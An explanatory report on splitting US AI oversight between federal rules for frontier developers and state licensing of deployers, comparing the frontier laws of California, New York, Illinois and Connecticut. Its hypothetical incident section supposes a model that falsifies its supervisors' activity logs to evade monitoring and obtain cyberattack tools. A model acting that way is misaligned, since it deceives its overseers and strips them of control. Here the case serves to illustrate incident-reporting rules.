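# Dividing AI oversight between federal minimum standards and state licensing of deployers

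## The actors, the legal powers and the proposed division

In the United States, Congress and the fifty states can all regulate artificial intelligence (AI), but the states have done most of the regulating so far. Congress had stalled on a national framework by June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws that 29 states had enacted in the year to July 1.

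One way to divide this activity is by type of company. The federal government would set minimum rules, mainly for the companies that build the most capable AI models. States would license the businesses that deploy those models, along with others in the supply chain that did not build them.

### From the trained model to the job applicant

Software that screens job applicants, for example, involves several parties. The developer is the company that trains a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge quantities of text and can then read, summarize and score new text. The host is the cloud company that keeps the model on its servers and lets customers send it requests over the internet. The integrator is the maker of human-resources software that connects the hosted model to its applicant-tracking product to read and score each résumé. The integrator may sell the product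 directly or through a reseller. The deployer is the employer that buys the product and uses the scores to decide whom to interview. More generally, a deployer is a business or agency that uses an AI system in dealing with the public or in making decisions about people. An auditor may test the product for errors or bias. The host, integrator, reseller, employer and auditor are all non-developer actors, because none of them trained the model.

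A company can become a developer without realizing it. Dean W. Ball's draft statute treats anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset) as the developer of the modified version. Under that wording, a human-resources firm that fine-tuned the model on past hiring decisions would become a developer.

A frontier developer builds the most capable models. Legislators usually define the category by the computation used in training, often more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and keep the heaviest duties for companies above a revenue threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, uses both tests. Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers.

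Legal texts define "deploy" less consistently than these definitions suggest. *AI Policy Defined*, a guide from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, explains that Colorado's 2024 AI law originally defined the word as using a high-risk AI system. In the U.S. House of Representatives bill, deploying a frontier model means making it available to third parties, which is something a developer does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most of their definitions could cover more than public release, in some cases expressly including a company's internal use of its own system. A state that borrowed its definition of "deployer" from the wrong statute could end up licensing developers such as OpenAI but not the employers that use their systems.

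The companies in the middle of the chain are the least regulated. An early version of a Virginia bill would have regulated integrators, and an early Texas bill distributors, but MultiState's survey found neither category in any enacted law. From 2027, however, California will forbid platforms that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering any that don't put required hidden labels in their output.

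### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over state law. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces a state law, happens in three ways.

- **Express preemption.** Congress writes into the statute that certain state laws no longer apply. The Airline Deregulation Act, for instance, bars states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services.
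- **Field preemption.** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for the states, even where the statute has no clause to that effect. Nuclear safety is the usual example.
- **Conflict preemption.** A company cannot obey both laws, or the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one. If Congress required employers to keep résumé scores for four years and a state required deletion after one, the state rule would fall.

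When Congress's intention is unclear, courts are supposed to presume that state law survives. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, a law review article on the division of power over AI, writes that courts apply this presumption erratically and that the Supreme Court has declined to apply it where a statute contains an express preemption clause. Judges then look to the plain wording, so much depends on a few words, and some of those now being proposed are untested. The White House's preemption proposal, for example, uses "undue burden", which Just Security pointed out has no established meaning in this area of law. Without a federal law to preempt them, state AI laws stand, subject to other constitutional limits such as the rule against discriminating against out-of-state business.

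A federal statute can set a floor, a ceiling, or a floor on some matters and a ceiling on others. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed but not undercut. If Congress required employers to tell applicants that software had scored them, a state could also require an explanation of the score. A federal ceiling is a rule that states may neither undercut nor exceed, so the same state could not add the explanation. A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. Congress might, for example, bar state rules on how companies train models but preserve state laws against fraud.

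In 2025 the House passed the boldest attempt so far to limit state AI regulation, a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. The ban would have put no federal rules in their place. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). Rubenstein argues that it would probably have been unconstitutional. Congress may displace state law by regulating private companies, but it may not give orders to state legislatures, and the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute on sports betting in 2018 for doing so.

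The same doctrine, the rule against commandeering, constrains the licensing half of the proposal. Congress cannot compel a state to enact or run a federal regulatory program, so it cannot order the states to license deployers. It can offer them money to do so, or it can create a federal license that applies in any state whose own licensing falls short, as it did for mortgage loan originators in the SAFE Act of 2008.

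### What a license adds

A license is permission that a business must hold before it acts. Lawmakers also have weaker instruments, which people often confuse. They apply to the employer with the résumé scorer as follows.

| Instrument | What the employer must do | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| License | Obtain permission before using the scorer | Refuse permission, attach conditions, suspend or revoke |
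| Registration | File its name and details of the scorer | Keep a public list and penalize a failure to file; ordinarily it cannot refuse the entry on the merits |
| Duty to give notice | Tell applicants that software scores them | Penalize a failure to tell them |
| Liability after harm | Nothing in advance | Make the employer pay once someone proves injury |

Liability depends on an applicant discovering that a score kept her from getting an interview and being able to prove it. Notice makes the discovery more likely, and registration helps officials know where to look, but under either one the employer can start using the scoring system without approval. Under licensing, the employer has to satisfy the agency before using the system. The agency can refuse the license, or grant it on condition that a person reviews every rejection and that the employer reports its results by race and sex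 each year. If the employer breaks either condition, the agency can revoke the license.

Courts can also stop a business. The Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 lets the attorney general seek injunctions. But the attorney general must bring a case and prove a violation, whereas a license applicant must show that it is fit. Licensing also delays every applicant, including harmless ones, and requires agency staff who can tell a good scorer from a bad one. If an agency lacks such staff and approves everyone who pays the fee, its licensing amounts to registration.

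The criteria for granting and withdrawing a license therefore matter as much as the requirement to hold one. The U.S. House bill, for example, would require officials to determine that a private auditor of frontier developers is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and to revoke the license if the auditor's audit plan proved materially misleading.

Licensing a business also differs from approving a product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses product approval for frontier models and compares it with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves its manufacture. A deployer license would instead apply to the employer and its conduct, so the same model could be acceptable for one employer to use but not for another.

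No state is known to have a general license for AI deployers. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists 136 AI-related laws from that year. Only 26 of them impose specific mandates on private developers or deployers, and none of the 26 creates such a license. The evidence for 2026 is less complete because several legislatures, including California's, had more laws to pass after the midyear count. A bill published by the New York State Senate would require the "registration and licensing" of high-risk advanced AI systems, but it defines a system's operator as the person who distributes the system and controls its development. An employer that only bought the résumé scorer would fall outside that definition.

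States mostly require disclosure from deployers, along with human review and bans on particular uses. Fifteen of the laws on MultiState's list apply to deployers in one industry or using AI for one purpose. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that might be mistaken for a person, Texas requires health practitioners to check AI-generated information before it enters a patient's record, and Nebraska forbids insurers' reviewers to deny care based solely on an algorithm. Colorado's 2024 law went further by imposing a general duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

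Some deployers, however, already need a license to do their work. The Texas Department of Savings and Mortgage Lending, in *AI and Blockchain in the Mortgage Industry* (2025), told lenders that the new Texas law lets agencies like itself impose sanctions on the businesses they license. New Mexico has directed its nursing board to write standards for AI in nursing. A mortgage lender or nurse who misuses AI may therefore face a regulator with power over their license. The employer in the hiring example usually does not, because states do not generally require a license to employ people.

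### The proposal and the arguments over it

In its simplest form, the proposal is a federal minimum for building AI and a state license for using it. The argument for the federal minimum starts with the worst risks, which cross state lines. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would endanger people in every state, wherever its developer was based. OpenAI, which would be regulated and has an obvious interest in facing one regulator, made this argument in a June 2026 blueprint. It added that the federal government has classified intelligence, expertise in weapons defense and secure computing facilities that no private company can match. States cannot match them either. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint, accepts that these assets are real but observes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed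 to test models with them do not yet exist in usable form.

The argument for state licensing is that harm from AI use falls on identifiable people in a particular place, and that states have long had authority over the health, safety and welfare of their residents. State agencies also already issue licenses, investigate complaints and discipline licensees. In finance they do some of this together, using a shared licensing platform that CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, says has been in service for 17 years. States differ in capacity, however, and Rubenstein, who favors a large role for them, concedes that those with more money and technical skill can build better oversight and leave residents elsewhere more exposed. A common minimum for state licenses is meant to narrow that gap.

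The White House would accept only part of this division. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in March 2026 it urged Congress to provide that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", while leaving them their general laws against fraud and for the protection of children and consumers. It also wanted no state to "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI. Screening résumés is lawful without AI, so if Congress adopted that language, a state that required a license to do it with AI could expect a challenge. To allow deployer licensing, Congress would have to exempt it explicitly.

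Critics of state regulation worry chiefly that companies will face fifty different sets of rules. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, described the states as a "growing patchwork" of separate regimes that could stifle innovation, and Rubenstein agrees that differing rules cost national companies money and burden small ones most. But he doubts that the states regulate independently, citing a bipartisan working group of more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states who coordinate their AI policy. Such coordination helps somewhat with disclosure laws, where a company can often write one notice to the strictest state's standard and use it everywhere. Each state grants licenses separately, however, so licensing makes the patchwork problem harder unless states agree to accept each other's decisions.

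State lawmakers fear that a weak federal rule would override stronger state ones. Those in states with leading AI laws attacked the March proposal on this ground, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, wants Congress to set a strong floor and leave states free to go beyond it. That would meet the lawmakers' objection but leave national companies with most of the current patchwork of state rules. A federal ceiling would reduce the patchwork but not meet the objection, and its timing adds a risk. Preemption can take effect on the day a statute does, while Khan expects the federal methods for testing frontier models to take years to build. California's frontier law is already in force, and if Congress displaced it before those methods existed, developers could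 have no working rule in the meantime.

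## How state rules for frontier developers differ, and what the differences cost

California enacted the first state frontier law, SB 53, in September 2025, and three states have since copied some or all of it. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, then negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original article with one that repeats long stretches of SB 53 almost word for word. Connecticut enacted SB 5 on May 27, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). Most of that law covers chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI, but one section covers frontier developers. Illinois's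 governor signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### What the laws require

The California, New York and Illinois laws all cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue (with affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,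 or evading its developer's or user's control.

The plan must address ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company, normally every three months. The laws leave the substance of the plan to the developer. None of them sets a maximum level of risk or lets an official stop a release because the model looks too dangerous.

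Connecticut's section is much narrower. It protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The table below draws on the text of each law. For California, it uses AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted statute. For New York, it uses the amending bill as introduced in January 2026, which has the same section headings and start date as the codified article, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The other two sources are the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

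| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut SB 5, section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state | Same thresholds | Same thresholds, for developers doing business in the state |
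| Published safety plan | Large developers; yearly review | Same, described "in detail" | Same, from 2028 | None |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 | None |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Disclosure statement every year, plus a share of the agency's costs | None |
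| Whistleblower duties | Yes | None in this law | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Same as New York | $1,000 per violation |
| Start date | January 1, 2026, the state's default date for new statutes | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plan and audit a year later | October 1, 2026; internal channel by January 1, 2027 |

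New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that lists their owners, offices and contacts. This is a registration requirement backed by a daily fine. It resembles a license, but neither text gives the agency grounds for refusing a statement on the merits.

California, New York and Illinois require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their million-dollar penalties apply only to large ones. A company that trained a model above the computing threshold, earned $400 million and concealed an incident would break all three laws but face none of these penalties.

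### Duplicate filings, different levels and contradictions

Differences between state laws can burden a developer in three ways. It may have to file the same information several times. It may have to meet the strictest version of a duty, such as the shortest deadline, when states set different ones. Or it may face contradictory duties, so that obeying one state's law means breaking another's. The four laws require many duplicate filings and differ in how strict several duties are, but they don't contradict each other.

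Most of the duplication comes from filings with state agencies. A large developer must send its summaries of internal risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It must also file largely similar disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. Documents published on a website involve less duplication because the safety plan covers the same ten topics in all three states, so a company can write one plan for all of them.

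The clearest difference in strictness is the deadline for reporting incidents. Pozza and colleagues call New York's 72 hours a marked departure from California's 15 days, even though the amendment brought the two laws closer in other respects. The state laws also differ in smaller ways. California lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule for internal-risk summaries, while New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to the schedule. Illinois requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. California and Illinois require monthly updates to an employee who has reported a danger, while Connecticut requires "reasonable" updates.

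The largest difference is the Illinois audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American requirement that large frontier developers undergo yearly independent compliance audits. The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and must see unredacted versions of what the company has published. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Publication will affect enforcement in other states, because the attorneys general of California and New York can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own safety plan. If a company uses one plan nationwide, they could read the auditor's account of where it departed from that plan.

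The laws don't contradict each other because they mostly require a company to do or publish something, and no state forbids what another requires. A developer that files a report within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. The laws would conflict if one state required developers to publish details of a security test and another prohibited it. Even then, the California and New York laws would allow a developer to redact whatever other federal or state law required it to withhold.

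The states also have less to disagree about because their laws prescribe so little. Each law leaves the developer to judge which dangerous capabilities are acceptable. New rules and amendments could change this. New York's office may adopt rules that add reporting and publication requirements. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and agencies in New York and Illinois will recommend changes to their own laws from 2028 and 2029, respectively. If the legislatures acted on different recommendations, a company could be a frontier developer in one state but not in another. Local rules are less of a concern in at least two of the states, because SB 53 displaces recent local rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk and SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the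 state.

The three reporting laws already contain a partial cure for duplicate filing. Each provides for the state to designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, after which a developer can comply with the federal rule instead. But the terms differ:

- **California** may designate such a rule, and the federal rule need not require any report to California.
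- **New York** may do the same, but a developer that takes this route must send New York copies of its federal reports at the same time.
- **Illinois** must designate qualifying rules, but a rule qualifies only if it also requires independent audits equivalent to the state's.

A federal rule that required prompt incident reports but no audits could replace California's filing and simplify New York's, but leave Illinois's duties unchanged. Drafters could avoid much of this unevenness, without preempting any state law, by writing the federal reporting rule to meet all three states' conditions.

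### One incident under four laws

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer has offices and customers in all four states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that a model working on the company's own software has been falsifying the activity logs its supervisors rely on, and has used the deception to get tools for a serious cyberattack. Nobody was testing it for this behavior. All three reporting laws count this as a critical safety incident, even if no one has been hurt, because the model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

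| State | What the developer files | Where | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Incident report | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | Incident report | The Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. |
| California | Incident report | The Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 |
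| Connecticut | Nothing | | |

The reporting forms require the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company could write one report by Thursday morning and send it to four offices, giving California its copy 12 days early. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws would also require disclosure to an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2. Under each law, the appropriate authority depends on the circumstances, so a single disclosure might satisfy all three.

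The deadlines become harder to apply if the engineers suspect something on Monday but do not confirm it until Friday. Illinois counts from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so its report would still be due on Thursday if Monday's evidence met that standard. New York counts 72 hours from either a reasonable belief or a determination that the incident occurred, so the company could argue for the following Monday. California counts from discovery, and a company that treated Friday's confirmation as the discovery would have until March 20. A cautious lawyer would file everywhere on the Illinois schedule. In practice, the different wording means the company may have to report a suspicion to Illinois before it is sure and correct the report later, which all three laws permit.

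The company would have further duties after the initial reports. Its next summaries of internal risk, which go to three states, would have to reflect any assessment it made after the incident. If it materially changed its safety plan, it would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. In Connecticut, an engineer on the safety team who had warned of the problem through the anonymous channel would be entitled to updates on the investigation, and the company could not punish her for the warning if she had reasonable cause to believe the problem posed a serious danger.

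A company that reported to none of the three states that require it could owe up to $3 million, or $1 million per state. If it already had a violation in each state, the maximum would be $7 million, because New York and Illinois raise their limits for later violations. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, those sums are 0.6 and 1.4 percent of annual revenue.

### What the cost estimates measure

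Opponents of state regulation most prominently cite a figure from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that, as CFO Dive notes, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* argues that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. According to CCIA's reasoning, state rules slow AI adoption, which lowers productivity and thereby hurts the federal budget. About $39 billion of the savings would come from lower procurement costs as federal contractors became more productive, and the other $561 billion would be tax revenue from a larger economy.

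About 94 percent of the savings, or $561 billion, is tax revenue that depends on how much state law would slow the spread of AI through the economy and how much that delay would reduce output. Federal taxes take roughly a sixth of national output, so raising that much revenue requires well over $3 trillion of additional output in ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own and that no independent estimate supports them. The total also seems to depend heavily on these assumptions. Trevor Wagener, the CCIA chief economist who produced the $600 billion figure, has elsewhere put the ten-year gain at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from procurement and up to $204 billion from taxes. The larger estimate has nearly three times the tax revenue and a smaller procurement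 saving.

S&P Global (2025) described the $600 billion as the effect of a ten-year pause in state regulation. A federal law that replaced state rules with its own duties would impose costs that a pause would not. The sum consists entirely of procurement and tax revenue, so it does not subtract any harm that the state laws might have prevented.

Whether or not the figure is a good estimate for state AI law in general, it is little use for estimating what frontier laws cost. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 apply to the few companies that train the largest models, and a hospital or retailer that adopts one of those models has nothing to file under these laws. Attributing trillions of dollars in lost output to a 72-hour reporting deadline would require evidence that frontier developers were delaying or withholding products because of it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's figures have the same limitation.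 Crenshaw (2025), writing for the Chamber, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its 2024 law, but that law concerned discrimination by AI systems in use.

CCIA's count of bills is better evidence of how much states are legislating than of how much their laws conflict. Its November 2025 analysis found that state lawmakers had introduced 1,134 AI bills that year and enacted 131, or about one in nine. Of the four laws compared here, only SB 53 had been signed by then. Companies do pay people to track bills and argue against them, but that cost is separate from the cost of complying with incompatible rules.

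The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organization, found in September 2025 that the feared conflict between state frontier laws had not materialized, though there was little yet that could conflict. California's governor signed SB 53 only at the end of that month, and New York's governor had not yet acted on the RAISE Act.

The laws of 2026 are a harder test of Carnegie's finding, which still holds if "conflict" means contradictory duties. New York moved toward California's text instead of keeping its own, and Illinois started from the same text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model as emerging. The finding does not hold if "conflict" includes duplication. No state required frontier developers to report incidents in September 2025, but three will from January 1, 2027, with reports going to four offices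 on two timetables. The later laws have also added duties more often than they have removed them. New York added the shorter deadline and the disclosure statement, and Illinois kept both and added the audit.

The dollar cost is still unknown because most of the overlapping duties have not begun. Under the rules as written, the extra burden for a large developer consists of several filings, a share of two agencies' running costs, legal work to track three versions of similar rules and, from 2028, a yearly audit. The audit will probably cost the most, but a single national law that required audits would impose that cost too, so it doesn't come from inconsistency between the rules.

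### How far one strict state can reach

Industry groups also object to the strictness of some states' rules, apart from any inconsistency between states. CCIA warns of both differences between states and unduly high burdens "in particular states." A developer typically trains a model once and offers it nationwide, so it cannot easily run one safety program for Illinois and a laxer one for Indiana. If Illinois requires an audit, the audit covers the developer's practices everywhere. Illinois legislators then set the rule for a product sold in Indiana, whose voters did not elect them.

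Defenders of state laws reply that a company can comply everywhere by following the strictest rule. For frontier laws this is largely right, as the incident example suggests. The company writes one safety plan and one incident report, on the shortest deadline. It still has to file separately and pay two sets of fees, and three attorneys general can bring cases over the same failure, but these are modest costs for a company with $500 million in revenue. The reply does not answer the political objection, however, because it depends on the strictest state's rule becoming the national one, which is what the critics object to. The disagreement is then about whether that state's rule is a good one and whether Congress should choose the national rule.

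The Constitution limits what a strict state can do, though less than the critics might hope. It gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost of compliance fell on farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the producers' argument that this effect on out-of-state business made the law invalid. It held that no general rule forbids state laws with practical effects beyond the state's borders.

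The producers' second argument relied on a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost that argument five to four, although five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Justice Barrett, voted against them because she thought judges could not weigh economic costs against the moral benefits that Californians sought. A developer with strong evidence of cost could therefore still bring such a challenge.

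A challenge to the frontier laws as written would be hard to win. They apply equally to developers inside and outside the state, and many leading developers are based in California, so a claim of discrimination against outsiders looks weak. Under the *Pike* test, a court would weigh the cost of some reports and an audit against a state's interest in preventing mass casualties. Challengers could still argue from *Ross*, where the Court distinguished the pork law, which governed sales in California, from laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

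New York limits its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and Connecticut's section covers only developers doing business there. The incident provisions in California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 contain no comparable limit. Read literally, the Illinois law would require a company to report an incident at a Texas laboratory involving a model that nobody in Illinois had used. This application is the most exposed to legal challenge, and a state could remove the risk by adopting New York's wording.

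The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states by other means. Broadband Breakfast reports that Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 assigned a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld part of a federal broadband grant program from any state whose AI laws count as "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force must persuade a court that an existing federal law or constitutional rule overrides it. After *Ross*, the dormant Commerce Clause is an uncertain basis for that argument. Congress could displace the state laws directly, as the House's FRONTIER Act originally proposed to do in part.

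The White House can put political pressure on a state without a legal theory, as it did in Utah in early 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) describes HB 286, introduced by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, as a transparency and whistleblower bill for frontier models. The bill followed the general pattern of the other states' laws, including a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, but it would also have required those developers to publish child protection plans, which none of the four enacted frontier provisions requires. A developer could have added such a plan to its existing framework, so the bill would have added a duty without contradicting the other states' laws. Deseret News (2026) reported at the start of the session that some of the state's leading AI policy experts feared the bill would hold back progress and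 put Utah at odds with the administration. The White House then sent a letter opposing the bill, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead on March 6.

It is hard to know whether the letter caused the bill to fail, since many bills die in committee without federal pressure. Similar pressure did not stop other states. In the months after the White House published its framework for a single national standard on March 20, the governors of New York, Connecticut and Illinois signed their bills. In Connecticut, CCIA had also asked for a veto, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", although the section on frontier developers requires no filing with the state.

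## Drawing the line between developer duties and deployer duties

Having Congress regulate developers and states regulate deployers decides both which company carries a duty and which government writes it. The first choice doesn't always determine the second. For example, an employer and its software supplier might both be able to catch a biased résumé score, and either Congress or a state could require them to look for one. Four working tests help, two for choosing the company and two for choosing the government.

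### Tests for the company and tests for the government

A duty should usually fall on the company that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which legal scholars call the least-cost avoider. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes better than any employer using the model can. But if an employer uses the model to screen job applications, only the employer can decide to have a person read every rejected application.

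A company given a duty also needs the facts to carry it out. An employer does not know what data went into its hiring model, and the developer does not know which applicants the employer rejected. When one company has the facts and another has the power to act, the law should also require the first to share what it knows, for example by making developers give deployers a record of known failures.

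Which government should regulate depends first on where the harm falls. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, cite an economic theory that assigns each issue to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its policy. A state that regulates résumé screening bears most of the effects because the applicants and employers are both there, but a state that sets rules on biological weapons does not. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, draws a similar rule of thumb from constitutional law, under which the states' case is strongest on local matters of health, safety and welfare, and the federal case is strongest on interstate commerce and national security.

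The last test is whether a local variation changes the product for everyone. An employer can post a notice only in its Illinois offices, but a developer cannot cheaply train a separate model for Illinois. This is partly a matter of degree. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that carmakers in the 1960s adapted to two emissions standards, California's and the federal one, but resisted any additional ones.

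| Duty | Who can act and has the facts | Where the harm falls | Would a state version change the product everywhere? | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether a model can help make a biological weapon | Developer | Anywhere | Yes | Federal, on the developer |
| Record a model's known failures for its buyers | Developer | Wherever buyers use it | Partly, if each state wants different tests behind the record | Federal, on the developer |
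| Compare résumé scores by race and sex among actual applicants | Employer, with the integrator's help | Applicants in the state | No | State, on the deployer |
| Tell applicants that software scores them | Employer | Applicants in the state | No | State, on the deployer |

The tests can sort individual duties, but not whole subjects such as "algorithmic discrimination." In hiring, for example, the developer is responsible for the training data and the employer for the hiring decision. A statute that assigned the whole subject to one government would put one party's duties under the wrong government.

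Even individual duties can involve both national and local interests. Bullock's example is airport noise, which comes from interstate travel but bothers people who live under the flight path. Courts, Congress, agencies and local governments took decades to settle who regulates it, and nobody could have done so a few years after the airplane was invented. He concludes that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law as problems appear. Any boundary drawn for AI today will probably need to be revised.

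### Cars and drivers

For decades, road safety law has regulated vehicles separately from their use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets standards for brakes, lights and airbags, while states license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic laws.

Once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, the U.S. Code lets a state keep its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical. The Code also defines a federal vehicle standard as a "minimum standard". Manufacturers may exceed that minimum, but states may not require them to. The reason is the local variation test, since without uniform rules manufacturers and drivers could face up to 50 sets of them, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA to States*.

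The federal ceiling on vehicle standards has two exceptions. A state may demand higher performance from vehicles it buys for its own use. And an injured person may sue a manufacturer under common law, which judges develop case by case, and the manufacturer can be liable even if its design met the federal standard. The Supreme Court narrowed this second exception in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), which barred a suit over a missing airbag because federal rules had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints.

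Licensing drivers raises no comparable problem, because a state can make its driving test harder without changing how cars are built. States also recognize each other's licenses. A driver with an Ohio license may drive in Texas but must obey Texas speed limits.

### Medical devices and doctors

In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration decides which devices may be sold, and state boards license the people who use them. Federal law bars states from imposing device requirements that differ from the federal ones.

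*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) illustrates the line between developer and deployer duties. In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to open Charles Riegel's heavily calcified artery, although the label warned against this use. The doctor inflated the balloon to ten atmospheres, two above the label's limit, and it burst. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design and labeling. The Supreme Court ruled against them, eight to one. It reasoned that the FDA had approved the device after a full safety review, and that a jury finding the design defective would in effect impose a different requirement. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress had meant to take away injured patients' remedy. The ruling did not protect the doctor, whose choice of device and pressure remained a matter for state malpractice law and the state's medical board.

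Federal review shielded a manufacturer from state claims when the FDA had judged the device safe, but not when it had only compared the device with an older one. *Riegel* concerned premarket approval, on which the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours per application. Most devices reach the market through clearance, a lighter process that took about 20 hours and in which the agency mainly checked whether a device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let state claims over a cleared device go ahead.

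That weakens the case for shielding AI developers from state law. Under the state frontier laws, no official judges a model before release. A federal law modeled on them would be even further from premarket approval than clearance is, and Congress would have little reason to make it as broad as the device clause. Bullock makes a related point when he calls that clause proportional to the complexity of the federal regime around it.

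Medicine is a better precedent for the states. A doctor may use a legally marketed device for a purpose the FDA never reviewed, and federal law bars the agency from interfering. The doctor's license is the check on that choice. General-purpose AI models have many such uses, because a deployer can apply one to a task its developer never tested.

### When the product is also the driver

Both splits assume that a person acts between the product and the harm. In a driverless car no person does, and the software the manufacturer designs also does the driving.

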